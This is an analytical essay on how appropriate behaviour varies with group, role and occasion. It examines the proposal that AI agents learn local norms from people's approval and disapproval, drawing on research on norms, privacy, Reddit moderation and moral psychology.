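# Context-dependent appropriateness in AI agents, and whether agents should learn norms from group sanctions

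## The argument and the background it needs

A mildly offensive joke may suit a comedy-writing assistant but be unacceptable from a customer-service agent, even if both run on the same AI model. *Societal and technological progress* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to illustrate what it calls appropriateness, the standard by which people judge whether conduct, speech or dress fits a given person in a given situation. An earlier paper by much the same team, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), describes two such assistants on one phone. A blue icon opens tech support and a red icon opens comedy writing. The same model runs both, so either app could do the other's work, but a user who taps red accepts the looser standard. If that user asks a tech-support question there and objects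 to a joke in the answer, it is fair to ask why they opened the comedy app.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a care home worker who, on the first day, has to find out where to walk without disrupting residents, when the television channel may change and how people line up for snacks. None of this is written down. The newcomer watches, makes some mistakes, gets a few frowns and corrections, and learns reasonably fast. A care robot in the same building would face the same problem. Some researchers argue that AI agents in general should solve it the same way, by learning from the approval and disapproval of the people around them. Judging that proposal requires knowing how such agents acquire their behaviour now.

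### Where a language model's behaviour comes from

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function, that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the network over an enormous body of human writing and adjust the weights so that it better predicts each next piece of text. People in that writing apologise, tease, scold and forgive one another, so the network also absorbs a good deal of ordinary social knowledge. In 2016, safety researchers worried about how a cleaning robot would know to throw away a stray candy wrapper but put aside a stray phone. They expected that a designer would have to spell out such common sense in a formula for the robot to maximise. Leibo and colleagues point out that this worry is outdated, because a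 language model already treats a phone as more likely to have an owner than a wrapper, and a user can simply tell it to act as a human janitor would.

After pretraining, the model can continue a sermon or a flame war equally well. Fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights further on a smaller and more selective body of data, gives it a more consistent manner. Developers show it examples of instructions carried out well. They also have people compare or score its answers, then train it to produce the kind that score well, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Leibo and colleagues compare these raters to a jury rather than to voters whose tastes the model comes to share, because the company gives them a rubric, sometimes a very precise one, to apply on its behalf. On this view, the manner of a commercial chatbot, which usually resembles that of a corporate helpline, is a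 product decision.

A third method, constitutional AI, uses rules that developers write in plain language. A model judges answers against these rules in place of human raters, and developers use its judgments for further training. Anyone can read the rules, but their effect ends up in the weights, as it does with ratings.

The remaining influence, which comes when someone uses the model, is the context window, the text available to the model as it produces an answer. This consists of standing instructions from whoever runs the app (the system prompt), the conversation so far, documents that the software has looked up, and notes or memories from earlier sessions. Text in the context window changes behaviour immediately, but only where that text is present. Changing the weights takes more time and money, and affects everyone who uses that copy of the model. A local custom can influence the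 model only through its weights or its context window.

Some inappropriate behaviour occurs because the model lacks context. A person who opens a chatbot knows who is asking and why, while the model may have no sign of whether it is addressing one reader or a crowd. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest giving it more information, such as the region, the kind of app, the day's news and the local holidays. That would surely help with the joke, but not much in the care home, where a robot could have the address, the date and a list of residents and still have no information about where the queue for snacks begins.

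### What makes a model an agent

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) use "agent" to mean a system that takes a general instruction from a user, makes a plan and carries it out in the world without someone approving each step. This is narrower than a standard textbook definition, which covers anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, including any chatbot. The essay's example comes from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who proposed testing whether a system could turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. To pass, an agent would have to research a market, design a product, sign contracts with suppliers, set prices, answer complaints and perhaps hire people.

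Nearly every item on that list raises questions of appropriateness that the instruction does not mention, such as whether the agent may raise prices during a shortage, which symbols can go on the packaging, and whether a supplier's political outburst is any of its business. If a chatbot misjudges such things, its reader can ignore the bad paragraph, but an agent may have signed a contract before anyone looks. Agents also increasingly deal with other agents as well as with people. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) mention some that had begun to browse public discussion boards for other agents' solutions to problems.

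### The argument in five premises

The case for learning from sanctions is spread over a number of papers. Put in order, it has five premises:

1. Appropriateness varies with context, which here means the group, the role of the actor and the occasion, taken together.
2. The variation is too large, too arbitrary and too fast-changing for developers to fix the right behaviour in advance.
3. Sanctions, the acts and remarks by which people convey approval or disapproval, carry the information that is missing.
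4. Agents built on language models can learn from sanctions.
5. Agents ought to let sanctions guide them.

If all five hold, agents should learn a group's norms (the standards that its members back with sanctions) from the group itself.

As the joke and the care home show, appropriate behaviour varies with context, and few people would dispute this. It is a much stronger claim that developers cannot fix the right behaviour in advance. Norms are too numerous to list because, as Wynn and colleagues observe, a group classifies almost everything its members might do. "You may read what you like" is as much a norm as a ban on certain books. Developers also cannot deduce norms from general principles, because many could just as easily have been different. In a 2025 talk, Leibo gives the example of someone who wears hot pink to a funeral, which harms nobody but could still provoke righteous anger.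 A stored set of norms would also go out of date quickly, since some norms change within a single episode of interaction.

These obstacles are serious only in combination. Models learn even a very long list of arbitrary norms well in pretraining, provided that the norms are stable and people have written about them. The premise is therefore strongest for norms that are local, unwritten or recent, and weakest for the manners of a large society that has been written about extensively.

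Hadfield and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. Economists have long recognised that no contract between an employer and an employee can cover every situation. Human employees fill the gaps by looking to the laws and customs around them. An agent's instructions are incomplete in the same way. Hadfield and colleagues add that the laws and customs are incomplete too, because they are general and somebody still has to work out how they apply to each case.

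The missing information might come from sanctioning, which Leibo and colleagues call a "universal API" (an API is the interface through which one program passes requests to another). People already correct each other this way, and they could correct machines the same way without learning anything new. But Wynn and colleagues stress that a sanction often consists of silence, avoidance or exclusion and does not name the rule that somebody broke. The premise can still hold if it claims only that many sanctions, observed over time alongside the behaviour that drew them, narrow down what the rule could be.

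Early experiments give mixed results on whether today's agents can do that narrowing down. In the test by Li and colleagues, the best model finished its task without breaking an unfamiliar norm in 55.3% of trials. Wynn and colleagues found that agents copied other agents' harmless habits along with the enforced rule.

The first four premises are largely empirical, because observation could show any of them to be false. They also involve some judgment, since how much variation is "too large" depends on how many mistakes people will tolerate, and whether an agent "can learn" depends on how well it must perform. The fifth premise is ethical, because facts about what a group disapproves of don't settle whether an agent should care. Leibo and colleagues accept that the appropriate and the morally good don't neatly match, and they recall that people once considered the practices of slavery appropriate.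 *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), an opposing paper, uses the example of bribery and argues that AI should refuse to help with it, however normal the practice is. Where officials and citizens treat bribes as an ordinary way of getting things done, an agent that learned from local reactions would presumably learn to help with them. Hadfield and colleagues want agents to help enforce norms as well as obey them, for instance by declining to do business with firms that flout the law, although the norms they have in mind are those of a democratic society governed by law.

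### Two groups, two theories

Two overlapping groups of researchers make most of this case. Leibo's group offers a theory of behaviour that starts with people. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) models a human being on a language model that has already absorbed a culture. On this account, people mostly complete a pattern rather than weigh costs and benefits, as if answering the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation ..." If people work roughly like this, a machine that completes patterns is at least the right kind of thing to learn manners. The group proposes an ecosystem of many specialised assistants, each of which takes its standards from the community that uses it and keeps adjusting to that community's feedback. The 2025 paper notes that these are the researchers' own opinions and not the position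 of Google DeepMind.

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University, leads the other group. It starts from an account of social order that Hadfield published with the political scientist Barry Weingast in 2012. They asked how self-interested actors without police could come to punish the same acts, and answered that the actors need to learn which acts are punishable from a shared source, such as village gossip or a supreme court. If punishment then follows reliably, they avoid those acts out of self-interest. The account doesn't require the actors to be human, so Hadfield and colleagues think that it can extend to AI agents. They therefore propose building agents with normative competence (roughly, the ability to notice sanctions, trace them to their cause and adjust) and institutions that such agents can consult when a norm is unclear. *NormGym*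 and *Reading the Room* both belong to this research programme.

The theories conflict, and Leibo and colleagues name the Hadfield and Weingast model among the rational-choice theories they hope to replace. They object that such theories require a modeller to decide beforehand what each actor wants and how much, when those wants are themselves products of the culture under study. The dispute matters less for the five premises, since both sides agree that sanctions hold norms in place, but it could matter to an engineer. On the rational-choice account, an agent needs a reason to avoid sanctions, such as the loss of future business, while on the pattern-completion account it may be enough that the agent has seen what usually happens. The two groups of researchers are nonetheless connected. They cite each other, and Hadfield is also a visiting researcher in a Google group, Paradigms of Intelligence,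 according to AI Frontiers' author page. James Evans, a co-author of Leibo's 2026 paper, lists the same group.

### The contrast with alignment

Both groups contrast their proposals with the usual picture of alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. In one common version, an aligned agent tries to do what its principal, the person it works for, intends. In another, it serves a single set of human values. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known statement of this second version in 2004, when he proposed that a powerful AI should pursue what humanity would wish for if people knew more and thought faster.

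Leibo and colleagues trace this second version to what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that reasoners will eventually agree if they have enough time and information and are free from bias. They do not make this assumption. A legislature can pass laws even though its members disagree about nearly everything, because they follow the chamber's rules and customs, and Leibo and colleagues think whole societies hold together in much the same way. So instead of asking how to align AI with human values, they would ask "How can we live together?" Pluralistic alignment is a more modest approach that gathers the preferences of many different people. Leibo and colleagues object that it still tends to reduce these preferences to one choice for one system, and Wynn and colleagues object that it treats them as fixed.

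Aligning an agent to its principal's intent can lead to much the same behavior as aligning it to community norms. A shopkeeper who wants the shop to do well also wants an agent that does not insult the customers, so an agent devoted to the shopkeeper's wishes would have good reason to learn the local norms. The two approaches differ when following a norm is against the principal's interests. Hadfield and colleagues imagine an agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer. A supplier who has been delivering late asks for a new contract and offers, in return, to tell a regulator falsely that the retailer's competitor has been selling unsafe products. An agent that follows intent alone has to work out whether the retailer would welcome this, whereas an agent that follows the community's norms would decide by those norms.

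## How appropriate behaviour varies with group, role and occasion

A comedy-writing assistant and a customer-service agent have different roles, and people use them on different occasions, so comparing them does not show which difference makes a joke acceptable. Cases in which only one thing changes are more informative, and they also help with the harder question of how much of appropriate behaviour varies.

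### Changing one thing at a time

Two friends in a cinema can chat at an ordinary volume until the film starts. After that, the same conversation is rude because the occasion has changed, even though the place and the audience are the same. Leibo and colleagues, who mention the cinema in their 2024 paper, also count people's states of mind as part of the occasion. Two coworkers could discuss a painful subject on most days, but it may be wrong to raise it when one of them is frightened or in pain. An agent could easily detect that a film has started, but it might well fail to notice that someone is frightened.

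The same paper illustrates the effect of role with a case from Earp and colleagues (2021). Someone makes a rueful joke about their own father, and a friend replies that yes, the father is the worst. Both remarks criticise the same man in front of the same people, but listeners may accept the joke and wince at the reply because they grant a son or daughter a right to criticise that they don't grant a friend.

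Leibo and colleagues quote a story by the philosopher Peter Railton that shows how appropriate behaviour can vary with the group alone. An airline cancels Martha's connecting flight in Dallas, and she has to stay the night. She rings Kim, a friend from college, without a second thought, and Kim offers her a bed. Railton then moves the scene to Tokyo, home of Kisho, an exchange student whom Martha also knew well at college. Martha would love to see Kisho, but she hesitates. She wonders whether a call out of the blue would be polite, whether Kisho would feel obliged to arrange something elaborate, and whether not calling might be a slight. She is still an old friend with an evening to fill, and only the customs are different. Martha realises that she doesn't know them, but other newcomers may not.

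Outside such stories, the three dimensions often affect one another. A culture determines which roles exist as well as how people should behave in them. The occasion can also override the group's usual standard. "Men should protect women" would be inappropriate to say among people who object to treating the sexes differently, but a fantasy-writing assistant serving those same people could still give the line to a medieval knight. An agent that had learned only what its users generally approve of would get this wrong.

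### Fitting the situation or weighing the consequences

James March and Johan Olsen, two scholars of organisations and politics, proposed that people handle such distinctions by asking three questions. What kind of situation is this? What kind of person am I? And what does such a person do here? The first question is about the occasion and the second is about the role. The answer to the third also depends on which group's customs apply.

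March and Olsen (1998), in *The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders*, call this way of deciding the logic of appropriateness. They contrast it with a logic of expected consequences, in which people choose by estimating how well each alternative would serve their objectives. Leibo and colleagues also turn this second logic into three questions: what are my options, what would follow from each, and which has the highest expected value?

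Martha is staying the night with Kim in Dallas. Kim's diaries are in the spare room, and they would interest Martha far more than the mediocre short stories she picks for bedtime reading. Kim would probably never find out if Martha read them. A simple weighing of consequences seems to favour the diaries, but Martha passes over them without a thought because a guest doesn't read her host's diary. In the morning, she helps herself to food from the refrigerator without hesitation.

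A more careful calculation could give the same answer if it put a high enough value on Kim's trust. It is therefore hard to tell from behaviour alone which logic someone is using, and March and Olsen think most actions involve some of each. They suggest that people may enter a new relationship for what they can get out of it, then come to rely on rules as they gain experience. They also suggest that either logic can be treated as a special case of the other. Rules can be seen as a way to save the effort of working out consequences, or calculation can be seen as one more thing that certain people do in certain situations. Leibo and colleagues take the latter view, and describe rational calculation as a practice that people learn when to use.

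Someone who calculates will also fall silent when the film starts, if only to avoid glares. The two logics differ more in the mistakes they lead to. A calculator goes wrong by misjudging how people will react, whereas someone who follows the three questions goes wrong by misreading the situation or their own role in it. Leibo and colleagues think language models fail mostly in this second way. On their account, a user who "jailbreaks" a model, or talks it out of its restrictions, has made it lose track of its role.

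### The same diagnosis in different hands

Privacy is a good example because one influential theory defines it as contextual integrity, meaning that personal information flows appropriately. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) explains that a flow is appropriate when it conforms to the norms of its social context, such as healthcare, education or the family. Nissenbaum rejects the idea that privacy means secrecy, because there is nothing wrong with sharing personal information when the flow is appropriate.

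A full description of such a norm specifies five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which it passes. Suppose a patient tells a doctor in confidence that they have epilepsy. The patient is both subject and sender, the doctor is the recipient, the information is medical, and the transmission principle is confidentiality. If the doctor then tells the patient's employer, the information and its subject stay the same, but the sender and recipient change. The doctor has also broken the condition of confidentiality, which most patients would call a betrayal.

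The doctor can properly tell a specialist who is treating the same patient, so passing the diagnosis on is not wrong in itself. The doctor can also properly tell the employer if the patient asks, perhaps to arrange safer duties. That disclosure has the same sender, recipient and information as the betrayal, and differs only in its transmission principle. An agent that handled medical records could therefore identify the subject, sender, recipient and type of information correctly and still do something seriously wrong.

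Knowing that it was in a hospital would not help the agent much. Nissenbaum warns against thinking of contexts as places, because roles, activities and purposes define healthcare. A change can matter even if the place stays the same. Nissenbaum argues that people in a public street can normally see who is looking at them, and that a video camera removes this reciprocity. She is responding to the camera's defenders, who say that any passer-by could have seen the same people.

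Contextual integrity can be used to judge norms as well as describe them. In many places, doctors must report certain diseases to public health officials, which departs from strict confidentiality. Nissenbaum (2009), in *Privacy in Context*, finds this acceptable because it supports the values that healthcare exists to serve, and not simply because other people's interests outweigh the patient's. Preventing contagion is one of the aims of healthcare. So although a clinic and a workplace have different rules, each set of rules may serve a fairly stable purpose. The theory does not measure how much the rules differ, and Nissenbaum acknowledges that many of the book's illustrations come from contemporary life in the United States.

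### What Reddit moderators remove

Reddit is a discussion site with more than a million communities, called subreddits, where members who serve as moderators can remove comments. In *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) used these removals to find out which norms communities share. They recorded comments as people posted them between May 2016 and March 2017, then checked a day later which ones moderators had removed. They excluded automatic notices, replies to comments that were already gone, and subreddits that had too few removals or were mostly not in English. This left 2,831,664 removed comments from 100 subreddits.

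To estimate whether the moderators of, say, a basketball forum would have removed a comment from a physics forum, the researchers trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, for each of 100 subreddits. They trained each one on comments that the subreddit's moderators had removed and an equal number that they had left up. They then ran all 100 classifiers on every removed comment and grouped the subreddits whose classifiers tended to agree. This produced six clusters of 3 to 43 communities, and four communities that fit no cluster. The researchers then used software to sort the relevant comments into topics, and three people read samples from each topic to identify which norm the comments had broken.

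| Scale | Norms found | Examples of what moderators remove |
|---|---|---|
| Macro: nearly all of the 100 communities | 8 | Racist or homophobic hate speech, misogynistic slurs, personal attacks, abuse of moderators |
| Meso: one or more clusters of communities | 21 | Comments that only say thank you, personal anecdotes, attempts at humour, mockery of religion or nationality |
| Micro: communities that stood alone | 15 | High-school science theories on r/askscience, Wikipedia links as a source on r/AskReddit |

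Some local norms would surprise a polite newcomer. Moderators of r/AskReddit removed Wikipedia links although no written rule forbade them. Hostility towards Muslims and immigrants emerged as a distinct violation in only one cluster of three communities.

These counts don't establish what share of Reddit's norms are local. They add up to 36 local norms out of 44, or about four-fifths, but some norms appear at more than one scale. The method also fixed the number of topics at ten for each cluster, and there were ten local clusters and only one site-wide cluster, so local norms had many more chances to appear. Doubling the number of topics turned up no new kinds of norm, which suggests that the lists are reasonably complete, but they don't show how much of the moderators' work each norm accounts for.

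Researchers also partly choose where to draw the line between shared and local norms. In the 2018 study, a norm counted as macro only if at least 96 of the 100 classifiers agreed on the comments that broke it. A follow-up dataset, *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019), used a threshold of 85.

More seriously, the agreement is between classifiers, not between moderators. The classifiers' average F1 score, which combines the share of removals a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct, was 71.4%, well above chance but far from reliable. A classifier also cannot learn a norm that nobody has broken. If no one has ever posted a spoiler in some community, its classifier may predict that spoilers are welcome there, which would make a shared norm look local. The choice of site has the opposite effect, making norms look more widely shared,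 because all 100 communities worked mainly in English and under the same site-wide policies. Groups with less in common would presumably differ more.

So we can't work out from the study what percentage of norms vary. But it is good evidence that some norms are widely shared and others are local, even among communities one click apart, and that the shared ones mostly concern attacks on people, while many of the local ones concern tone, relevance and style.

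### A constant principle behind the customs

Under one of the eight macro norms, moderators nearly everywhere removed opposing political views about Donald Trump, but which views counted as opposing depended on the subreddit. Communities share this norm only if we describe it abstractly enough. A sceptic could say the same about appropriateness in general, arguing that all groups may demand respect and differ only in how people express it. For example, some places of worship expect a man to take off his hat when he enters and others expect him to put one on, but both gestures show respect.

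This may be true, but the premise is about behaviour, so it still holds. An agent that knows only that it should show respect doesn't know what to do about the hat. The comments that said nothing but thank you are a harder case for the sceptic. Chandrasekharan and colleagues suggest that moderators removed them because they please one person and are noise to everyone else trying to follow the discussion. Removing them could be described as respect for other readers. But if respect can require thanks in one place and forbid them in another, knowing the place provides nearly all the useful information.

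A constant principle would still be useful, because it would narrow down a newcomer's guesses and help someone who had blundered see what kind of offence they had given. There is some evidence that cultures share some principles but weight them differently. Awad and colleagues (2018) collected over 40 million decisions from people around the world about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. According to Leibo and colleagues' summary of the results, people generally preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, but the strength of these preferences differed between cultures. Two groups could therefore agree on all these principles and still disagree about whether to save one young person or three older ones.

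Leibo and colleagues go further and deny that people build their local ethics on a shared human core. They follow the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who called a culture's full and particular morality "thick" and whatever all cultures might have in common "thin". On this view, people feel violations of purely local norms as strongly as violations of shared ones, and can't easily tell which of their norms outsiders share. Moore and Gottlieb respond in their course slides, *Appropriateness*, by asking whether there isn't something we could all agree an AI shouldn't do, such as kill all of humanity to make paperclips.

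The 2024 paper's answer to this kind of example is that even the goal of preventing AI from killing everyone is controversial, because people disagree about how much money and effort to devote to it. That seems to miss the point, because a dispute over resources doesn't show that any group finds the killing acceptable.

### Acts that seem wrong whatever the group says

The developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel used evidence from children to argue for a fixed core. In the research collected in *The Development of Social Knowledge* (1983), interviewers described a misdeed and asked whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, or if another school had no rule against it. Children tended to say that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine if the rules permitted it, but that hitting another child would be wrong regardless. Turiel called the first kind of violation conventional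 and the second moral, and argued that people recognise moral violations by the harm or injustice they involve. If he is right, a large and important class of judgments doesn't vary with the group's opinion, and people can make them without consulting local sanctions.

Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues (2007) challenged this in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*. They argued that earlier experiments had relied too heavily on playground harms. They asked adults about other kinds, such as an officer whipping a sailor, and varied whether the act took place centuries ago, when it was customary, or in recent times. They also varied whether the relevant authorities permitted physical abuse in military training. Many participants judged a harmful act acceptable only when custom or authority allowed it. Harm alone therefore doesn't guarantee that people will judge an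 act wrong in every context.

People also condemn acts without being able to name anyone they harm. For example, some firmly condemn cleaning a toilet with the national flag, even in private.

Still, the whipping and the training are special cases, because both occur inside institutions that claim a right to punish or toughen their members. Participants may have thought that permission made the act discipline rather than cruelty. The results make the boundary of the core uncertain, but they do not show that there is no core, or that people would accept an unprovoked beating if an authority approved of it.

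Leibo and colleagues offer a different explanation of why some norms feel absolute. They hold that moral talk is a kind of sanctioning, which they call moralization. Someone who calls an act immoral is claiming that the norm against it takes precedence over other norms and applies very widely, and hearing this makes people more likely to comply. The norms a person has absorbed most deeply then come to feel unconditional, while others still feel dependent on what people expect. If so, people could have learned from their group the conviction that an act would be wrong whatever the group said.

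This could explain the feeling, but it explains the pattern less well. Parents drill children every day in how to dress, yet the children Turiel describes treated clothing as a matter of local rules and hitting as something else. Leibo and colleagues leave the question open. They allow that norms which reduce harm or promote equality within a group may be universal, perhaps because no society could last without them, and say that their theory requires only that a large part of appropriateness be arbitrary. They also note that people may consider it immoral to steal from members of their own group but permissible to steal from outsiders. So even if every group has a rule against stealing, groups can differ over whom it protects.

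The premise survives these objections in a narrower form. The details of conduct vary most with context, such as how to address people, when to speak, what to pass on and which contributions are welcome. Prohibitions on attacking or gratuitously harming people vary much less, although groups disagree about their exceptions and scope. An agent could therefore learn most of these prohibitions in pretraining. On r/science, for example, it would already know to avoid slurs and personal attacks, but it might still post a joke that the moderators delete.

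## What norms and sanctions are

When the moderators of r/science delete a joke, they may be applying a standard that the community shares, or one of them may have found the joke unfunny. An agent that learned from the deletion could therefore pick up either a norm or one moderator's taste. Whether agents can learn norms from sanctions depends on what "norm" and "sanction" mean, and researchers define them differently.

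### Patterns of sanctioning

Leibo and colleagues start from conventions. Following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, they define a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. For example, English speakers answer the phone with "hello". They have to say something to show that they are listening, but another word would do just as well, and they would switch if everyone else did. Woodworking techniques also spread from person to person, but a technique is not a convention if people copy it because it makes sturdy furniture.

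The researchers define sensitivity to convention by imagining edits to a person's memories. Let p(a | o, m, c) be the probability that a person does a after observing o, given memories m and context c. Suppose that, in a fraction f of the relevant memories in which people did a, a is replaced with a different act, a′. The person is sensitive to convention if replacing a in all of those memories makes a less probable and a′ more probable, and if the probability of a′ rises steadily with f. For example, if every memory of people saying "hello" became a memory of them saying "duck duck duck", a person who is sensitive to convention would start greeting people that way. Two descriptions count as the same act if swapping them changes the person's predictions by less than some small amount, ε.

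Each convention has a scope, which is the group that reproduces it. A family whose members wash their hands when they come home has a convention of narrow scope. A convention of generic scope holds across a large group of people who are mostly strangers.

Sanctions, which convey approval or disapproval, have a similar formal definition: s is a negative sanction against a in context c if adding memories in which someone does a, and someone responds with s, makes a less probable. In their 2024 paper, Leibo and colleagues compare two sets of memories that differ only in the response:

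p(a | o, m′, c) < p(a | o, m, c)

Here m contains a memory of someone doing a, and m′ contains the same memory with the response s added at the end. This is the better comparison because a remembered violation is also a precedent. Someone who hears that ten people jumped a queue and got shouted at learns both that people shout at queue-jumpers and that people jump queues.

A norm combines convention and sanctioning. Choosing a over a′ in context c is normative when people have at least one convention, generic in scope, of approving of that choice or disapproving of the opposite one. The sanctioning has to be conventional, but the behaviour doesn't. For example, people may praise good woodworking by convention although woodworkers do it for practical reasons. Conversely, some conventions need no disapproval to sustain them, such as manufacturers making nuts to fit existing bolts.

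On this definition, a sanction need not reach the person it is about. If you tell a friend that the prime minister acted inappropriately, the prime minister presumably never hears of it. But your friend learns what people expect of a prime minister, which may affect whom the friend criticises or votes for later.

The restriction to generic scope excludes customs that depend on people's history with one another, such as friends taking turns to pay for dinner. A care home is a less clear case, because the residents know each other well but a new worker or robot arrives as a stranger. A newcomer can learn from the residents' frowns whether or not the standard behind them is generic in scope, so there is little harm in using "norm" more broadly, for any standard that a group backs with a shared pattern of sanctioning.

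### Punishment in each member's interest

In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2011) use a small model to show why self-interested people might punish wrongs done to others. In the model, two buyers regularly pay the same seller in advance, and the seller can sometimes save money by delivering badly.

Suppose, for example, that a seller has two buyers, each order costs 100 to buy and 60 to supply, and everyone values a gain in the next period at 90% of the same gain now. A bad delivery saves the seller 60. If only the cheated buyer boycotts the seller for one period, the seller loses a later profit of 40, worth 36 today, so cheating is profitable. If both buyers boycott, the seller loses 80, worth 72 today, and cheating is no longer profitable.

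The second buyer can gain by giving up a purchase over somebody else's bad delivery. Suppose a good delivery is worth 150 to this buyer, and the seller has an opportunity to cheat on one order in ten. The buyer loses an expected gain of 35 by missing a period. But if joint boycotts stop the cheating from then on, the buyer gains an extra 15 in each later period, worth 135 in total today. The buyer also has a reason to keep joining in. If the buyer refused, the others would conclude that the arrangement no longer suited everyone and stop expecting support, and the seller would go back to cheating.

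But the buyers may disagree about what counts as a bad delivery, and neither can fully predict the other's judgment. They need a shared classification of acts as wrongful or not, from a source both can consult, such as village elders or a merchants' guild. The classification doesn't have to match either buyer's view exactly. With these numbers, the second buyer would join the boycott even if the classification covered only a little over a quarter of the deliveries that buyer objects to. The buyer who starts the boycott goes without goods for two periods, and would need the classification to cover more than half of the deliveries he or she objects to, even if the other buyer were certain to join.

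The original model concerns law, in which an identifiable body deliberately chooses the classification. Later work applies the same structure to norms in general. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) defines a norm as the content of a normative social order. Such an order consists of a classification of all actions as punishable or not, and a scheme for penalising the punishable ones. The paper considers third-party punishment, in which ordinary group members penalise violations that did not harm them. *Normative Modules* (2024) adds that a normative social order is stable when most agents mostly comply, and that punishment can be as mild as criticism.

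Punishment serves only those whose help the group needs. Hadfield and Weingast point out that if two members of an elite can deter the seller by themselves, the shared classification can ignore bad deliveries to a peasant. The model explains how a group could sustain a norm, whether or not it is fair.

### Expectations and conditional preferences

Sanctions play a smaller part in *The Rules We Live By* (2006), by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. On her account, a rule for some type of situation is a social norm if enough people know that it applies and would prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow the rule (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people will conform only if they also think that others may reward or punish them, but the two expectations are enough for the rest.

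The preference has to be conditional on what others do. People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter and expect one another to, but each would wear one regardless, so this is only a shared habit. A person who is willing to divide something equally only as long as others do too has a conditional preference. Bicchieri also distinguishes social norms from conventions by the problem they solve. A convention helps people who mainly want to coordinate, whereas a social norm often requires them to give up something they want.

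On this account, a norm can exist without anyone visibly following it. Bicchieri's example is the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers described by the anthropologist Colin Turnbull. He reported that they repaired leaking roofs at night so that neighbours could not offer help and create a debt, and hunted alone and in secret to avoid having to share. An observer would have seen very little reciprocity, although a norm of reciprocity explains why they hid what they were doing.

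### The same queue under each account

All these researchers would find a norm at a bus stop where passengers queue, expect each other to queue, and scold anyone who pushes in. Now suppose people still queue, believe that others expect it of them, and would stop if the others stopped, but nobody objects to a queue-jumper, even in gossip afterwards. Bicchieri would still call this a norm, while Leibo and colleagues would call it only a convention. Hadfield and Weingast would see no norm either, because nobody punishes pushing in.

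At another stop, bystanders tut at every queue-jumper, as people in that town have always done. This deters a few passengers, but most push in anyway. Queueing is normative there by Leibo and colleagues' definition, because the disapproval is conventional and widespread. The kind of order Hadfield and Weingast describe has broken down, because most people do not comply. On Bicchieri's account, the norm exists but is not being followed if enough passengers would queue when they expected others to.

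An agent that learned only from sanctions would therefore push in at the first stop, where everyone expects it to queue, and might queue at the second, where hardly anyone else does. To learn to queue at the first stop, it would also have to watch what people do or ask them what they expect.

### What sets a sanction apart

In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that measures how well an agent has done, usually by a formula that a designer chose in advance. A sanction such as a tut has no fixed size, and people have to learn that it is a bad sign. Everyone who hears it can also learn from it, and Leibo and colleagues note that sanctions are often about a role, such as how pedestrians or senators should behave, more than about one individual. Developers can convert disapproval into a reward, as they do when they train a model on people's ratings, but a score alone does not record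 who disapproved, what they disapproved of or the occasion.

Instructions are closer to sanctions. In an example from the same paper, Alice sees an apple and a banana. If she remembers that Bob asked her to save him the apple, she will probably eat the banana, but the request doesn't apply to other apples. If she remembers that eating apples is forbidden, she will avoid them in many situations. An instruction usually tells someone what to do beforehand, whereas a sanction responds to what someone has done, and observers can generalise from the sanction.

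The formal definition doesn't completely separate the two. In its shortest form, it covers any socially caused information that makes an act less probable than the alternative, which would include Bob's request. Requiring the information to follow an act still isn't enough. If someone pushes to the front and a passenger calls out that the bus is full, other people become less likely to push forward, though nobody has expressed disapproval. The informal part of the definition, that a sanction conveys approval or disapproval, is therefore needed to exclude such cases.

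Private retaliation expresses disapproval, but it may reveal nothing about the group. A passenger who loses a place and trips the queue-jumper may be acting only on a personal grievance. Retaliation is evidence about the group only if it is based on a shared classification. According to Leibo and colleagues, courts in medieval Iceland decided who was guilty, but the injured party normally had the right to collect the fine and could sell that right to someone better able to enforce it. A victim who took revenge in this way was also carrying out the group's judgment.

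A single user's thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer is a sanction too, since it conveys disapproval, but it is weak evidence of a norm. The user may have found the answer rude, slow or wrong. If a thousand members of one community independently marked down the same kind of joke, that would be much stronger evidence.

### Hard cases

If nobody breaks a norm, there is nothing to sanction. In the market that Hadfield and Weingast describe, if deterrence succeeds, the seller never cheats and the buyers never boycott, so a newcomer could watch for years without learning what would happen if the seller cheated. The classifiers in the Reddit study had the same difficulty with violations that nobody had committed. Bicchieri notes that an observer has to find out what people believe to tell whether they avoid an act because a norm forbids it or for some other reason.

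The norm still exists on Hadfield and Weingast's account, because the buyers would boycott a cheat if one appeared. It is harder to count as a norm under Leibo and colleagues' definition, which relies on the weight of precedent. People may remember old violations, hear about others through gossip, or extend their disapproval from similar acts. But if nobody has ever heard of a sanction against anything of the kind, it is hard to see what the precedent would consist of.

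The researchers disagree about norms that nobody enforces, as in the case of the silent bus stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes an account by Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood that may lie between their positions. On this account, norms make people accountable to one another, which puts them in a position to praise or blame. The silent passengers could have a norm in this sense if they all accepted that any of them would be entitled to complain.

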